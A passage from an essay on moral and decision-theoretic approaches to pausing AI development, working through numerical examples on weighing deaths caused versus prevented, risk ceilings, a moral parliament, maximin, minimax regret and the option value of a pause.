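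One way to allow for this is to give more weight to deaths that people cause than to deaths they fail to prevent. Suppose going ahead carries a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone, which is 80 million expected deaths, and a three-year pause would remove the risk but let up to 186 million people die. Counting all deaths equally favours going ahead. The pause is better if causing a death is at least 2.3 times as bad as failing to prevent one. People who think rights cannot be weighed in this way cannot use this method, but they have to explain why airlines may fly over people who never agreed to the tiny risk of a crash.

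Respecting what people would accept can also conflict with the total when everyone's interests are known. In an example that Mogensen adapts, an official draws one of 100 tickets to determine the welfare of Afryea and Beom-seok, who are both cautious about risk (*k* = 2).

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A: Afryea | 2.005 | 5.005 | 0.005 |
| Option A: Beom-seok | 0.005 | 2.005 | 2.005 |
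| Option B: Afryea | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Option B: Beom-seok | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Option A gives a slightly higher total whichever ticket comes up, but both people prefer B. Afryea values A at 1.995 and B at 2, and Beom-seok values A at 0.029 and B at 0.05. Mogensen thinks the reason to choose B is respect for the two people, not the goodness of the result. The same method can't be applied to people who may never exist, because they have no level of welfare in outcomes where they don't exist. It could guide a decision about a pause only through the pause's effects on people who will exist either way.

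### Deciding by rankings and ranges

An incomplete ranking of outcomes can still settle some choices. Suppose people agree that flourishing is better than both control by AI and extinction, but cannot rank those two against each other. If these are the only possible outcomes, a pause is better whenever it makes control by AI or extinction less likely without making the other more likely. If a pause makes control by AI three percentage points less likely but extinction one point more likely, the ranking doesn't settle whether to pause.

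This method requires value judgments about how to group futures into classes. For example, "AI control" includes both tyranny and comfortable dependence, so a pause could make AI control less likely and still make things worse if most of the remaining cases were tyrannies. Splitting the class would reveal the problem, but people would then have to decide how to rank the new classes.

People who disagree about the scores can use ranges instead of single numbers. One delay in the earlier examples makes both AI control and extinction less likely, and gains 0.04 − 0.03*a*, where *a* is the score for AI control. If *a* can be anything from 0 to 1, the gain is between 0.01 and 0.04, so the delay is worthwhile for every score in that range. The other delay also makes large-scale suffering more likely, and gains 0.035 − 0.03*a* + 0.005*s*, where *s* is the score for suffering. If *a* is between 0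 and 0.7 and *s* is between −10 and −1, the gain is between −0.036 and 0.030, so the ranges don't determine whether the delay is worthwhile.

If the range for *s* stops at −2.5 instead of −10, the second delay is always worthwhile. So the choice of endpoints can affect the decision as much as the choice of a single score. A narrow range brings back false precision, but if the range includes every sincere opinion, one extreme opinion can block any decision.

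### A ceiling on risk

People who think expected benefits cannot justify imposing a grave risk may prefer a fixed limit on the chance of catastrophe. Nobody could then run an AI system that exceeds the limit, however much good it might do. If the next system would exceed it, developers must pause until researchers have made that system safe enough.

Such a pause can fail in practice. Gan shows that if progress also has a deadline, a pause has to begin before danger exceeds the ceiling, last long enough to make the resumed work safe, and end in time to meet the deadline. In one of his scenarios, even an immediate pause would need 35.5 months of learning to keep later danger under the ceiling, but the deadline allows only 12. Anyone who insists on both limits then needs a different policy, or has to decide which limit matters more.

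The level of the ceiling is also a value judgement. A 1 per cent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01 per cent chance means 800,000. Choosing between these limits means deciding how many expected deaths to accept for the benefits of AI or to avoid the deaths that delay would cause. Risk also accumulates over time. If the three companies in Gan's example all stayed at their monthly limit of about 1.6 per cent for a year, the chance of catastrophe would be about 44 per cent. A ceiling meant to protect people's rights should therefore limit their total exposure, not only the risk from each company or in each month.

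A single ceiling also treats every forbidden outcome alike. If it covers any loss of control, making a takeover less likely to kill people does not help a policy meet it. Separate ceilings for extinction, takeover and large-scale suffering would correct this, but setting them requires judging how much worse one outcome is than another.

### A parliament of moral theories

Bostrom and Ord have suggested that a person unsure about ethics imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote, and the proposal with the most votes wins. But they act as if each proposal's chance of winning equaled its share of the votes, which gives minorities something to trade. The person doesn't have to convert the theories' values into a common unit.

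Suppose the total view has 40 seats, the view that only people now alive count has 35, and a rights-based view has 25. The delegates for the total view want a ten-year pause. The delegates for people now alive want no pause, mainly because they want new medicines soon. The rights delegates want a worldwide vote before anyone launches superintelligence. All three groups might accept a four-year pause that exempts specialised medical AI and ends with a vote. Averaging scores for "pause" and "no pause" would not produce that compromise, because it was not one of the options.

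The outcome depends heavily on what happens if talks fail. If development continues by default, the 35 delegates who want speed can hold out for a much shorter pause. If development stops by default, they have to offer more. The person imagining the parliament has to choose that default, along with the seats and the voting rules. Each delegate also needs to know how much to give up, according to their own theory, for an extra year of safety research. The parliament therefore still needs numerical values within each theory, even though it doesn't need exchange rates between them.

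### Worst cases and regret

Other rules don't use probabilities. Suppose we don't know whether AI is already safe enough, would become safe with five more years of research, or would stay deadly whatever researchers do. In the scores below, we subtract 0.05 for the delay and assign 0.4 to a world without superintelligence.

| Policy | AI is already safe | AI needs five more years | AI stays deadly |
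|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause five years, then build | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Ban permanently | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The maximin rule picks the policy with the best worst case. Here that is the ban, because building can end in extinction with or without a pause. The rule needs only a ranking of the worst cases, but its result depends on which remote possibilities people decide to include. If they include a nuclear war that could destroy humanity under any of the three policies, all three have the same worst case and maximin cannot choose between them.

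The minimax regret rule instead compares each result with the best one in the same column and selects the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. Building now could fall short by 0.95, the pause by 0.4 and the ban by 0.6, so the rule selects the pause. If a world without superintelligence scored 0.6 instead of 0.4, the largest shortfall would be 0.6 for the pause and 0.4 for the ban, so the rule would select the ban. The two policies tie when that world scores 0.5. Minimax regret doesn't require an estimate of the probability that AI is deadly, but it still requires the disputed score for a world without superintelligence.

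### Keeping options open

The pause in the table ends with a launch even if researchers find that AI would be deadly. A more sensible policy is to pause for five years, find out which of the three cases is true, and then either build or stop. This policy scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.4. Its worst case is as good as the ban's, and its largest shortfall is 0.05. If the three cases are equally likely, being able to stop raises the expected value of a pause from 0.63 to 0.77.

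This is the best general argument for a temporary pause, because it appeals to people with very different values. They can agree to wait for evidence without agreeing on what they will do with it. But the pause has to produce evidence, and decision-makers have to be free to launch or not launch in response. If companies would launch whatever the research showed, the extra 0.13 would disappear. If the pause became a permanent ban, the policy would score 0.4 in every column.

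People also have to judge which options are worth keeping. Leaving open a future of trillions of digital minds is an advantage to someone who holds the total view, but not to someone who expects most of those minds to suffer. And a five-year pause closes the option of a longer life for many people who are now 85.
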